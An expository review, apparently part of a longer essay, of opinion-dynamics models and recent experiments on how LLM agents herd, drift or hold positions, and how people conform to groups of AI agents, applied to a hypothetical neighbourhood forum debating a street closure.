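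The local proposal to close a street to cars resembles topics on which models lean the same way. In IssueBench, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote most positively about environmental and social justice issues, including reducing carbon emissions. Models could lean in favor of the street closure too.

The wording of the proposal could matter just as much. In the Swedish study, no model wrote mostly against any proposal when the request was neutral. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender, but also 0.79 in favour of repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, which is the opposite political direction. Some of this may come from the requests, since one of the "neutral" examples asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The forum's agents might likewise favour the closure partly because somebody proposed it. An owner could check by asking the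 same model for posts about closing the street and, separately, about keeping it open to cars. If the model supports both, its leaning depends on how the proposal is worded.

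## Whether a shared leaning makes AI agents committed

If the forum's agents lean towards closing the street, their first posts will favour it. The argument's second premise is that the agents will keep favouring the closure even after most of the 4,000 residents reply that they are against it.

An AI agent can respond to disagreement in three ways. A committed agent never changes its position. A drifting agent yields to what it reads but keeps returning towards its leaning. A following agent takes the position of whoever is around it. When agents are free to change position, most drift or follow, depending on the model and the question. The fully committed agents in these studies are nearly always those whose positions the researchers fixed.

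### What each kind does to a majority

The Friedkin–Johnsen model shows the difference most simply. Let x be the residents' average opinion, ν the agents' leaning and β the weight that agents give to that leaning. If they give the rest to what residents write, the agents' average opinion is

y = βν + (1 − β)x

A committed agent has β = 1, a following agent has β = 0, and a drifting agent is somewhere between. Residents give the agents a share a of their attention. With y in place of ν, the earlier equation for the residents' final average becomes

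x = λh + (1 − λ)[(1 − βa)x + βaν]

This is the equation for committed agents with an attention share of βa. A drifting agent with β = 0.5 therefore counts as half a committed agent, and a following agent counts for nothing because it only repeats residents' opinions back to them.

The naming game and the voter model give similar results. Suppose a drifting agent states its leaning half the time and otherwise repeats whatever it last heard. The table uses the listener-only version of the naming game, the 340 street agents for the voter model, and a 10% attention share with λ = 0.3 for the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

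| Kind of agent | Naming game: critical mass | Voter model: time until opposition falls to 37% | Friedkin–Johnsen: shift in residents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 7.2% | 13 rounds | 19% of the gap |
| Drifting (β = 0.5) | 13.4% | 25 rounds | 10% |
| Following | None, they join the majority | Average support doesn't change | 0% |

The 340 agents make up 7.7% of accounts. At that share, they overturn the majority in this naming game if they are committed, but not if their opinions drift. In the voter model, agents whose opinions drift still overturn the majority, but they take longer.

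### Agents that follow

The zeros in the last row rest on the assumption that agents follow as people do. If agents join more readily than people, they can change the outcome without any leaning of their own.

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested this by giving AI agents two experiments that people had already taken. In the first, 277 people chose between carbon capture policies, and in the second, 284 chose between messaging apps. Participants saw each option's features and the share of peers who already supported or used it, and they could also reject every option. Five models then made the same kinds of choices, each time playing one of the participants, with that person's age, education, income and other traits.

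From the choices, the researchers estimated each participant's adoption threshold, which is the share of peers who must already have adopted an option before the participant does:

τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

U₀ is the value of staying with the status quo, U_A is the value of the option's features, and γ is the value that peers' support adds. In both experiments, all five models had lower average thresholds than people.

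A threshold can be low because the agent gives a lot of weight to its peers' support (a large γ) or because it already leans towards the option (a large U_A), and only in the first case is it following its peers. Most of the models clearly followed their peers a lot. In the policy experiment, peers' support accounted for 13% of the total importance of all the attributes for people, which made it the sixth most important. The figure was 24% for DeepSeek, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 51% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini was the exception at 12%, although additional support from peers still influenced it more than it influenced people.

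Feng and colleagues then simulated how the policies and apps would spread through 18 friendship networks from American schools, with 25 to 1,877 students each. They gave some students human thresholds and the others AI agents' thresholds, and started with 1% of the network as adopters. Across 155,520 simulations, adoption rose with the number of AI agents. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network, policies had 1.14 times as much support and apps had 2.22 times as many users as in an all-human network.

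In these simulations, nobody drops a policy or an app after adopting it, so the results show how agents that follow others speed up something that is spreading, but not how the same agents would behave once opinion turned. The simulations also assume that people give a neighbour's choice the same weight whether the neighbour is a person or a program.

Granovetter's threshold model shows how much this could matter on the forum. In the earlier example, a quarter of members firmly favoured the closure, the others had thresholds between 30% and 70%, and support stayed at 25%. If 8% of the accounts are instead AI agents that join as soon as 10% of accounts have, and the rest are divided as before, the firm supporters make up 23% of accounts. The agents join them and raise support to 31%, which is enough to bring in the first of the wavering residents. Support then rises to 33%, 36%, 41%, 50%,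 65%, 91% and 100%, although the agents had no view on the closure. If a quarter of the residents had been firmly against the closure and the rest undecided, the same agents would have turned the whole forum against it.

In that sense, agents that follow others amplify whatever is already spreading, which may be something people wouldn't otherwise have chosen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment, with 13 models in place of people. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and recommended any they liked. Some groups had no information about others' choices, while in the other groups each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far.

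Seeing the counts pulled agents' recommendations away from what isolated agents preferred. By a standard measure of divergence, the effect was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most recommended came first. With the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later ranking better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did, in all 13 models. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that isolated listeners liked, but the AI groups showed no consistent movement of this kind. The comparison is rough, since people listened to the music and agents only read lyrics. But isolated agents running the same model shared preferences among the songs, and a visible count was enough to override many of them, so sharing a leaning did not make these agents committed to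 it.

AI models differ in how much peer disagreement it takes to change their answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, told it what percentage of its ten peers disagreed, and asked for a final answer. As disagreement increased, the chance of a switch followed an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then rising steeply, then leveling off. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically kept its answer until more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched at 40% to 50%.

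On the forum, it would matter whether the agents count accounts or posts. About 92% of accounts are against the closure, which is enough to move either model. But the 340 agents write so much that only 57.5% of posts in the earlier example are against it. At that level, an agent on Gemini 1.5 Flash might well hold its position, while one on GPT-4o-mini would probably give way. The agents' own posts could therefore keep some of them from changing position, even though a count of accounts would have moved them all.

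### Agents that drift

In the studies so far, agents reacted to numbers. When they discuss a subject that their training has covered well, something else also influences them.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how a peer's stated confidence changed a model's own in single exchanges. The study tested eight small models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights. Each model received a chat history in which it had already given its confidence in a statement, such as 35%. It then received a message reporting a peer's confidence and gave a new figure. The study used 45 statements (some true, some false but widely believed, and some unsettled), seven starting confidence levels, seven peer confidence levels and four wordings of the message. Including controls with no peer message, there were 73,080 exchanges.

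If two people's opinions move towards each other by the same fraction, their average stays the same, but the models' average changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 0.19 per exchange on true statements and fell by 0.09 on false ones, so that model drifted towards what it had learned. For the smallest Qwen model, it rose by 0.23 on true statements and 0.25 on false ones, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a view about the statements. Models also moved away from the peer's opinion in 5% to 24% of the exchanges where the two were far apart, which cannot happen under any averaging model.

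Even a much smaller bias adds up. If each exchange moves the average by b, T exchanges move it by Tb, until it reaches the end of the scale. At b = 0.02, thirty exchanges move a population's average from 0.3 to 0.9. Dhayalkar turned the measurements into an update rule for each model and simulated 10,000 agents with it for 30 rounds. Populations based on four of the eight models ended up confident in false statements. For the two smallest Qwen models, starting at an average of 0.3 or 0.7 made practically no difference. Groups of 12 real agents drifted in the same direction as their simulated versions, which is some evidence that the rules were realistic.

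In these populations the end point depends on the model more than on the opinions that agents start with. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found the same with a different method. They assigned opinions to 30 agents, let them exchange posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and scored each post on a scale from against to in favour. Then they fitted several opinion models to the results. The fullest one, apart from an adjustment for like-minded neighbours, was

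z(t+1) = λ_self z(t) + λ_neigh n(t) + λ₀ z(0) + λ_b b

Here z is the agent's opinion, n is the average opinion of its neighbours, z(0) is the opinion it started with, and b is one fixed opinion that all agents running on the same model move towards. The four weights add up to 1.

The term with b made by far the largest difference, cutting the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The starting opinion hardly mattered, with a weight of at most 0.04, even though the researchers reminded each agent of its assigned opinion every time it wrote. AI agents seem to be drawn to an opinion that came with the underlying model, rather than to their original opinion as people are in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

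The fitted weights give an estimate of β. An agent's own persistence (λ_self) affects only how fast its opinion settles, so if the small λ₀ is left out, β is λ_b / (λ_b + λ_neigh).

| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 79% | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 67% | 84% | 56% |

If agents treated residents' posts as they treated each other's, each of these would count as at least half a committed agent, and Llama 3.1 would nearly always count as a whole one. That is a large assumption, and Probine and colleagues also warn that b may include effects of the prompt or of the program that scored the posts, as well as a leaning. For Gemma 3 on climate change, including b made the prediction slightly worse. Still, on questions like these, the drifting agents look closer to committed agents than to followers.

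Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann separated some of these influences in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025). They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, and asked about each statement in a positive and a negated form to detect any tendency to agree regardless of content. Llama 3.1 8B strongly tended to agree, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to disagree. In all six models, though, the pull towards a default stance on the topic explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single influence. The default was far from neutral on matters of scientific consensus and close to neutral on matters of taste, such as whether pizza is better than sushi.

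The strength of a model's existing view may explain why language models follow their peers in one experiment and drift back to their own position in another. A model with no strong view about an app adopts the view of its peers, but on vaccines it has a strong view to return to. The street closure is probably in between, because models tend to write favourably about environmental proposals but have no training data on this particular street.

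Opinions in these discussions moved mostly in the first round or two and barely changed after that. The two most capable models that Brockers and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, responded to their partners about as much as to their default stance, or more, but they changed their opinions least overall. Hashemi and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since models that scored higher on a general index of ability herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were sorted by popularity. More capable models may be harder to move from the opinions they hold, whether those came from training or from instruction. If so, commitment could become more common as models improve, but two studies with quite different tasks are weak evidence of a trend.

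### Committed agents among AI agents

Agents that drift or follow are also part of the audience. If a few committed agents can win them over, 60 opponents among the forum's 400 agents might turn the other 340, or the 340 might turn the 60.

Dhayalkar's simulations suggest that stubborn agents can't move a population's average opinion much. He fixed up to 10% of the 10,000 agents at a confidence of 0.95. The average moved by at most 0.15, and part of that shift came from including the fixed agents in the average. Consensus, however, became much rarer. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 90.7% of runs ended in consensus when there were no stubborn agents, but only 16.7% did when 10% of the agents were stubborn. With Llama 3.1, the figure fell from 100% to zero.

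Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population instead of winning it over. But the fragmentation may be partly an artefact of how consensus is defined. A run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of opinions is below 0.12. If that calculation includes the stubborn agents, and 10% of the population is stubborn at 0.95, the standard deviation exceeds the limit even when everyone else agrees exactly on a value below 0.55. The small movement of the average opinion is a more reliable result. The Friedkin–Johnsen model would predict it if the language model's default stance anchors agents as original opinions anchor people.

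A smaller study, *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, found much more movement. It used 50 agents on Llama 3.2 and fixed some of them at "strongly agree", or 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average movement of the other agents after ten rounds.

| Fixed agents | Friedkin–Johnsen prediction | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
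| 4% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| 12% | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 |

On vaccines, immigration and a fourth topic, climate change, the agents drifted a long way towards agreement even without fixed agents, so the fixed agents were pushing in the direction the model already leaned. AI safety regulation is the better test because the agents didn't drift on it by themselves, yet making 20% of the agents fixed still moved the others about three times as far as predicted. Some of the difference from Dhayalkar's result must come from the set-up. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, every agent read the opinions and reasons of all 49 others in each round, whereas Dhayalkar's agents met one neighbour at a time and received only a number for that neighbour's confidence. The fixed agents in the smaller study also pushed only towards "agree", so it can't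 show whether they would have moved the others as far towards "disagree".

Whether a minority opinion survives among AI agents can depend on which answer the minority holds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 100 agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash into networks and asked whether their feeling about green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. One fifth started with one answer and the rest with the other, and all of them could change their answers. A minority that answered yes disappeared in every run, usually within four or five rounds. A minority that answered no often survived, and in the network where every agent saw all the others, the population never reached agreement.

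The model's switching points explain the result in that network. For this question, an agent that had said yes typically switched when 55% of its peers disagreed, but one that had said no switched only at 95%. Each member of the minority saw about 80% of the others disagree, which is enough to switch a yes minority but not a no minority. The agents were practically committed to no, though no one had told them to be stubborn.

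Most outright reversals of an AI majority have come from the naming game. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested four models in groups of 24 or 48 agents. The agents had long agreed on one of two letters, and their memory of recent rounds contained only that letter. The researchers then added agents that always produced the other letter.

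The smallest share of committed agents that could overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Much of this range came from differences between the letters. Each model had a strong letter, which groups tended to settle on when they started without a convention, and a weak one. Moving a group from the weak letter to the strong one took far fewer committed agents than the reverse. Groups on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak letter even with no committed agents present. Agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, so the bias came from interaction, as it did with some of the word pairs that Flint and colleagues tested.

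Committed agents can tip an AI population, as in the models, but there is no single threshold like the 25% from experiments with people, because the critical mass depends on whether the committed agents push with the population's drift or against it. The ordinary agents showed very little commitment of their own. After a mismatch in the first round, Llama 3.1 agents switched letters 97% of the time in the second.

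### Do the models know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these results reveal any group behaviour. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so an agent that recognises the game may just reproduce what the literature reports. From outside, this would look the same as a convention emerging. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would settle on one option.

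Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models recognise a different game from the one they are in. The prompt describes two players and mentions no population. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one player or many, every answer was one player. Agents that kept their first successful letter, as the models recommend, would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. The researchers also cite the reversals. If agents were following a script in which the group converges on a convention and keeps it, a committed minority could never overturn it, and Llama 3.1 groups wouldn't drop a convention unprompted.

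The reply refutes the idea that agents recite a known ending, but it is less effective against the weaker objection that they learned "match your partner" from textbooks. An agent following that rule would also change letters when its partners keep choosing the other one, so a reversal doesn't rule out knowledge of the game. Ashery and colleagues accept that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model remembers.

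Whether the behaviour carries over to the forum matters more than where it comes from. Agents there get no points for matching, and a thread about a street looks nothing like a coordination game. If the models yield because the task resembles a game that rewards yielding, they might hold their position much longer in an ordinary argument. In the studies by Probine and by Brockers, which used discussions without rewards, agents did move more towards the default stance and less towards their partner.

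### What makes an agent committed

An owner's instructions are the most obvious way to commit an agent to a view, but just assigning it an opinion works poorly. Probine's agents moved away from their assigned opinions despite constant reminders. Some of Brockers' agents didn't hold theirs even at the start, when the opinion was extreme and the model resisted it. A stronger instruction is to keep arguing for one side whatever others reply. Experimenters have given agents this order in groups that include people, but the forum's owners did not.

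Further training works better than an assigned role. Brockers and colleagues trained copies of the Mixtral model on Telegram messages about climate change, 725 for each of five positions. Each copy's default stance moved toward the position it was trained on. The copy trained on strong disagreement with the need to act settled on the negative side, where the original model did not stay. Training changes where an agent drifts to but doesn't stop the drift. A developer, or an owner with a few hundred examples, could use this method to produce agents that keep returning to a chosen opinion.

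The wording of replies also has an effect. In Dhayalkar's simulations, changing only whether messages sounded neutral, assertive, hedged or long-winded moved a population's final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. With most models, assertive messages left the population less confident in the statement than neutral ones did. Residents who argue more forcefully might therefore change how the agents respond, but not always in the way they want.

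What an agent reads and remembers may matter most. An agent set to post once a day without opening the replies never sees disagreement. Even on the most compliant model available, it will write from its leaning every day, except when random variation in its wording takes it to the other side. It is committed by the definition used in the models. Starting each post with no memory of earlier ones has a similar effect, because the agent loses any argument that persuaded it the day before. But forgetting doesn't stop an agent from being swayed if it can see the state of opinion as it writes. Feng's agents had lower thresholds than people even when they had no memory of their earlier choices, since each new question told them what their peers thought.

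The 340 street agents would probably be a mixture. The student's forgotten agent may never read a reply. The retired teacher's agent summarises whole threads, so it takes in the residents' objections every time. Suppose 100 agents don't read replies, 140 drift with β = 0.5 and 100 follow. By the earlier formula, they are equivalent to 100 + 70 + 0 = 170 committed agents, or 3.9% of accounts. In the naming game, that is well short of the critical mass under either rule, and the majority against the closure survives. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, if residents weigh all posts equally, the agents' effective share of attention falls from 42% to 21%. With λ = 0.3, the residents' opinion then moves 33% of the way towards the agents' opinion instead of 49%.

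## Experiments that mix people and AI agents

Counting the 340 street agents as 170 committed ones assumes that residents respond to an agent's post as they would to a neighbour's. Researchers have only begun to test this by putting people and AI agents in the same group. In the most detailed experiment so far, a few agents seemed to help people agree on a position of their own, a larger minority of agents disrupted that agreement, and the agents' position prevailed only when they outnumbered the people. Other experiments surround one person with several agents. When the agents all agree, they clearly influence the person's answers to questions of fact, but experiments on questions of value have produced conflicting results.

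### Twenty-four players and one shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 players spend 40 rounds describing the same tangram, a figure made of seven flat geometric pieces. The figure could be seen as a sitting rabbit or as some triangles and a square. In each round, players met in random pairs. Each wrote one English sentence about the figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The score set their pay for the round, from a loss of one yuan to a gain of two. Players in Centola's experiments also earned money by matching, but here they could earn some for a partial match too.

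The researchers recruited 127 people through Chinese universities. They told participants that a partner might be a person or an AI agent, but not how many agents there were, if any. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. The researchers explained the game to the agents and instructed them to earn as much as they could, but didn't give them a description to promote.

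To measure agreement, a program converted each sentence into a list of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues did with models' answers, and took the cosine of the angle between two lists as their similarity. A group's agreement is the average similarity over all pairs of players in the final round:

agreement = Σ cos(e_i, e_j) / [N(N − 1)/2]

Here e_i is the list for player i's sentence, and the sum runs over every pair. With N = 24 there are 276 pairs. Chen and colleagues also adjust for each player's habitual style, but the adjustment cancels out in the group's average.

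| AI agents | People | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 8.0% stronger | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 23.1% weaker | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% weaker | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 4% stronger | People |

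The last column compares how far people moved towards the agents' first-round descriptions with how far agents moved towards people's. With three agents in the group, the agents mostly adapted to the people. With eight or more, people moved more than the agents did, but when agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side moved far enough for the whole group to agree. When agents made up 75%, the group agreed again, this time on the agents' kind of description.

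Part of this pattern comes from how agreement is measured. The score is an average over all pairs, so it falls if people settle on one description and agents on another. Pairs with one person and one agent make up 23% of the total with three agents, 46% with eight and 52% with twelve. A low score can therefore mean that two groups each agree internally but differ from each other, rather than that there is general confusion. These mixed pairs can't explain the whole pattern, because agreement was lower with eight agents than with twelve.

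The measure also inflates the score of the group with 18 agents. In that group, 55% of the pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people, so agents that resemble one another can produce a high score almost by themselves. The six people's movement towards the agents' wording is better evidence that the agents led the group.

### Whose words and whose ideas

Chen and colleagues traced the origin of every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds. They counted who used each word in the three rounds after it first appeared, then adjusted the counts for the number of agents and people. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7% on this adjusted measure.

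With this adjustment, a score of 50% means that agents and people contributed equally per head, so the score is not the agents' share of the final words, as the paper describes it. At 60.7%, each agent contributed about 1.5 times as much as each person. Without the adjustment, the agents' share of early uses would be roughly 44%, still more than their third of the group.

The agents had less influence on ideas. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into clusters, such as those that saw an animal and those that listed shapes, and traced these the same way. With eight agents, the agents' adjusted score for ideas was about 36%, so each agent contributed a little over half as much as each person. People were using the agents' words to express largely human ideas. With 18 agents, the score for ideas reached 100%.

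The descriptions changed accordingly. The group with three agents ended up using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". An AI model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The ratings averaged 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. Chen and colleagues argue that a comparison with a familiar object is easier to remember and pass on to newcomers. If so, the group with 18 agents had agreed on a worse description, although its agreement score was almost as high as the other group's.

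### Why eight agents mattered so much

Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's. This is the kind of shared leaning the argument's first premise describes, and it came from the model alone. A person who met several agents kept reading similar sentences.

The agents also changed their behaviour less than people did. Both borrowed more in the first 20 rounds and settled down in the last 20, but people borrowed more than agents early on. The agents did adapt, so they weren't committed in the strict sense. They resembled the drifting agents in the discussion experiments.

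To test whether the agents' persistence caused their influence, the researchers ran two further groups with eight agents and 16 people. In one, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, and the ratio of the agents' influence over ideas to their influence over words fell from 0.60 to 0.34.

In the other group, agents had instructions to keep their wording as stable as possible and make only small adjustments. The ratio more than doubled, to 1.30, so these agents had relatively more influence over what the group talked about. But agreement fell by a further 9.6%, to about 0.48, so the added influence didn't help them win the group over.

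By contrast, the naming game's equations predict that a fully committed third of the players will win over nearly everyone else within about ten rounds, even if all the others start with the rival word. Chen's persistent agents had 40 rounds and no established convention to overcome. They were not fully committed, because they were allowed small changes, but the form of the task probably matters more. Players in the naming game must keep or drop a whole word, whereas players describing a tangram can earn a bit more by adding "triangle" to a sentence about a rabbit without dropping the rabbit description.

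The choice of model also matters. When the researchers replaced the eight agents' model with a smaller one from the same family, with 7 billion weights instead of 32 billion, agreement rose to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistent wording between rounds, which left people free to converge among themselves. Since eight agents disrupted agreement with one model but not the other, predicting the outcome requires knowing how consistently the agents behave as well as their share of the group.

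### Wording that people took for AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their past exchanges. For each one, they guessed whether their partner had been a person or an AI agent and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. Ratings were 0.46 points lower when people guessed AI, after controlling for the share of agents in the group, the sentence's length, and its similarity to the person's own wording and to the group's average. People were also more willing to adopt sentences closer to the group's average wording.

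This reluctance faded as agents became more common. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt wording they attributed to AI. Yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have gone along with the agents because everyone else did, rather than because they liked the result.

The evidence at that end is thin because the six people together rated at most 54 exchanges. Most of their partners were agents, so sentences that looked human may have stood out only because they were unusual. It is also uncertain throughout which judgment causes the other. People might reject a sentence because they think an AI wrote it, or they might guess AI because they think the sentence is a bad description. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to label sentences as human or AI at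 random.

On the street forum, residents who recognise the agents' style might discount their posts at first. If that style appeared in nearly every long thread, it could start to seem like the normal way to write there.

### One group for each share

Chen and colleagues ran one group for each of eight conditions, with 127 people in total. The five groups with different shares of agents had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, and the three variations had 16 each. The small p-values in the paper are based on differences between players within these groups. Those players had copied one another for 40 rounds, so they aren't independent, and the tests can't show how much a second group with the same mix of people and agents would differ.

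Results might differ a lot between groups. In games like this, an appealing sentence in the third round can spread through one whole group, while another group may never come up with it. The 8% gain with three agents could easily be luck of this kind, and so could part of the recovery with 18.

The evidence is stronger that agreement breaks down at intermediate numbers of agents. Agreement was low in all three groups with eight agents on the stronger model, whether the agents' instructions were neutral, imitative or persistent, and in the group with twelve agents. However, all four groups are compared with a single all-human group, which may have agreed unusually well.

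The players and the task also limit how far the result generalizes. People writing in a second language may borrow a fluent partner's words more readily than native speakers would. All eight groups described the same figure, and nobody had a stake in whether it was described as a rabbit.

### Half a network on red meat

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a health question, which is closer to an opinion. They asked whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They arranged 25 positions in a 5×5 grid. Those in the upper half started with statements that red meat causes these diseases, and those in the lower half with statements that it doesn't.

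People filled every position in one network, Grok agents filled every position in another, and a third was half people and half agents. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position, read the previous statements from that position and its neighbours, and chose "the answer this group would most likely agree with". A minute later, the participant rewrote it to reflect the group's views. Participants didn't know which statements came from AI.

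The researchers scored each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or mixed) and used the variance as a measure of polarization. It starts at about 0.99 when 14 statements say yes and 11 say no. The final values were:

| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 on average | 0.33 on average |
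| Half and half | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended with the least polarization, and none of its final statements denied the harm. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that agents may have acted as bridges between the two sides, for example by writing statements that combined them. They call the result preliminary, and there was only one mixed run. Based on the effect size the paper reports, the final scores of the 21 Grok-only runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the 0.25 difference between the mixed and all-human networks. If networks with people vary as much, that difference may be due to chance.

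Low polarization also doesn't show which position prevailed. The variance would be zero whether everyone adopted the agents' position or settled on a neutral one. The loss of every "no" statement might reflect a leaning in Grok, the participants' sensible reading of the evidence, or chance.

The task also made agreement easier, because participants reported what the group would accept rather than what they thought. When the researchers told the agents in Grok-only networks to give their own opinions, polarization averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36. Each person also took part only once, so nobody defended an earlier position. In Friedkin–Johnsen terms, the design leaves out the original opinions that keep a real population from shifting freely.

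### One person facing several agents

Surrounding one person with AI agents is cheaper than filling a group with people, so more researchers have done it. These experiments can show whether people respond to a group of agents as they would to a group of people or treat all the agents as one source, but they can't show a population tipping.

Earlier experiments with machines had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one experiment in which people did not conform to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist.

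Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues, one of them self-driving cars, with one, three or five language-model agents. The agents supported the person's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. They made the same arguments however many agents there were.

People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away. Five disagreeing agents were no more persuasive than three, and some people who faced five moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with them, people who talked to five became more extreme in their views than people who talked to three.

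With more agents, participants reported more pressure to agree but didn't report getting better information. In written answers about conversations in which the agents opposed or supported them, 3% mentioned pressure with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. One person said the agents seemed like a school clique. Part of the pressure may come from the design, since a host agent pointed out that the others all agreed.

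This kind of pressure can change what people say without changing what they think. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which people chatted with AI agents playing their coworkers. Participants assigned to a conservative-leaning chat expressed more conservative positions than those assigned to a liberal-leaning one, even after the researchers accounted for participants' own politics.

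### Questions of fact

Unanimous AI advisers have a large effect on people's answers when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people in Japan to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each of 50 cases, participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

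The table covers people with three advisers. The first two columns of figures show how often people switched to the advisers' majority answer after disagreeing with it. The other two show how often people kept a correct answer when that majority was wrong.

| Task | Switched: all three agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept correct answer: all three agreed | Kept correct answer: two against one |
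|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser roughly halved how often people switched. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomly assign how the AIs split, so cases where the AIs agreed may have differed from the rest. But the right-hand columns include only cases where the person was right and the AI majority was wrong, so better advice can't explain the results in those columns.

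The number of advisers mattered much less than whether they agreed. People did not consistently switch more often with three or five AIs than with one, and presenting the AIs in a more human way didn't raise conformity on average. Song and colleagues also found no extra shift beyond three agents. These results don't fit well with models in which every additional committed agent adds the same pressure. They suggest that the first few agents may produce most of the effect on a reader, provided that none of them disagrees.

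Such unanimity is common when agents share a leaning. If a resident reads posts from three of the forum's 400 agents, chosen at random, all three will favour the closure 61% of the time, compared with about 12% if the agents were evenly divided.

### Facts against values, and opinion against confidence

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, compared discussions of facts and values. Each of 127 people discussed a factual statement and a value statement with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds of messages. One factual statement was that koalas belong to the bear family, and one value statement was that customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion and after each round.

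One group of people faced three agents that opposed their view throughout. Another group faced one agent that opposed their view and two that supported it. The rest started with one opponent, and the supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On the factual statements, people who faced three opponents changed their ratings most. At every measurement, they had changed their ratings more than people who watched the opposition grow. In the last two rounds, they had also changed them more than people with a single opponent. On the value statements, the number of opponents made practically no difference.

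However, these results are about the size of the changes, not their direction. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the net movement towards the opposing view didn't differ reliably between the three set-ups, even on facts. A united group of agents made people reconsider more, but some people moved further from the agents' view.

In Lee and Lee's statistical model, ratings on factual statements changed by an average of about 24 points across all three set-ups, regardless of direction, with a net shift of 9 points away from the person's original side. Ratings on value statements changed by about 11 points, with a net shift of 1 point towards the original side.

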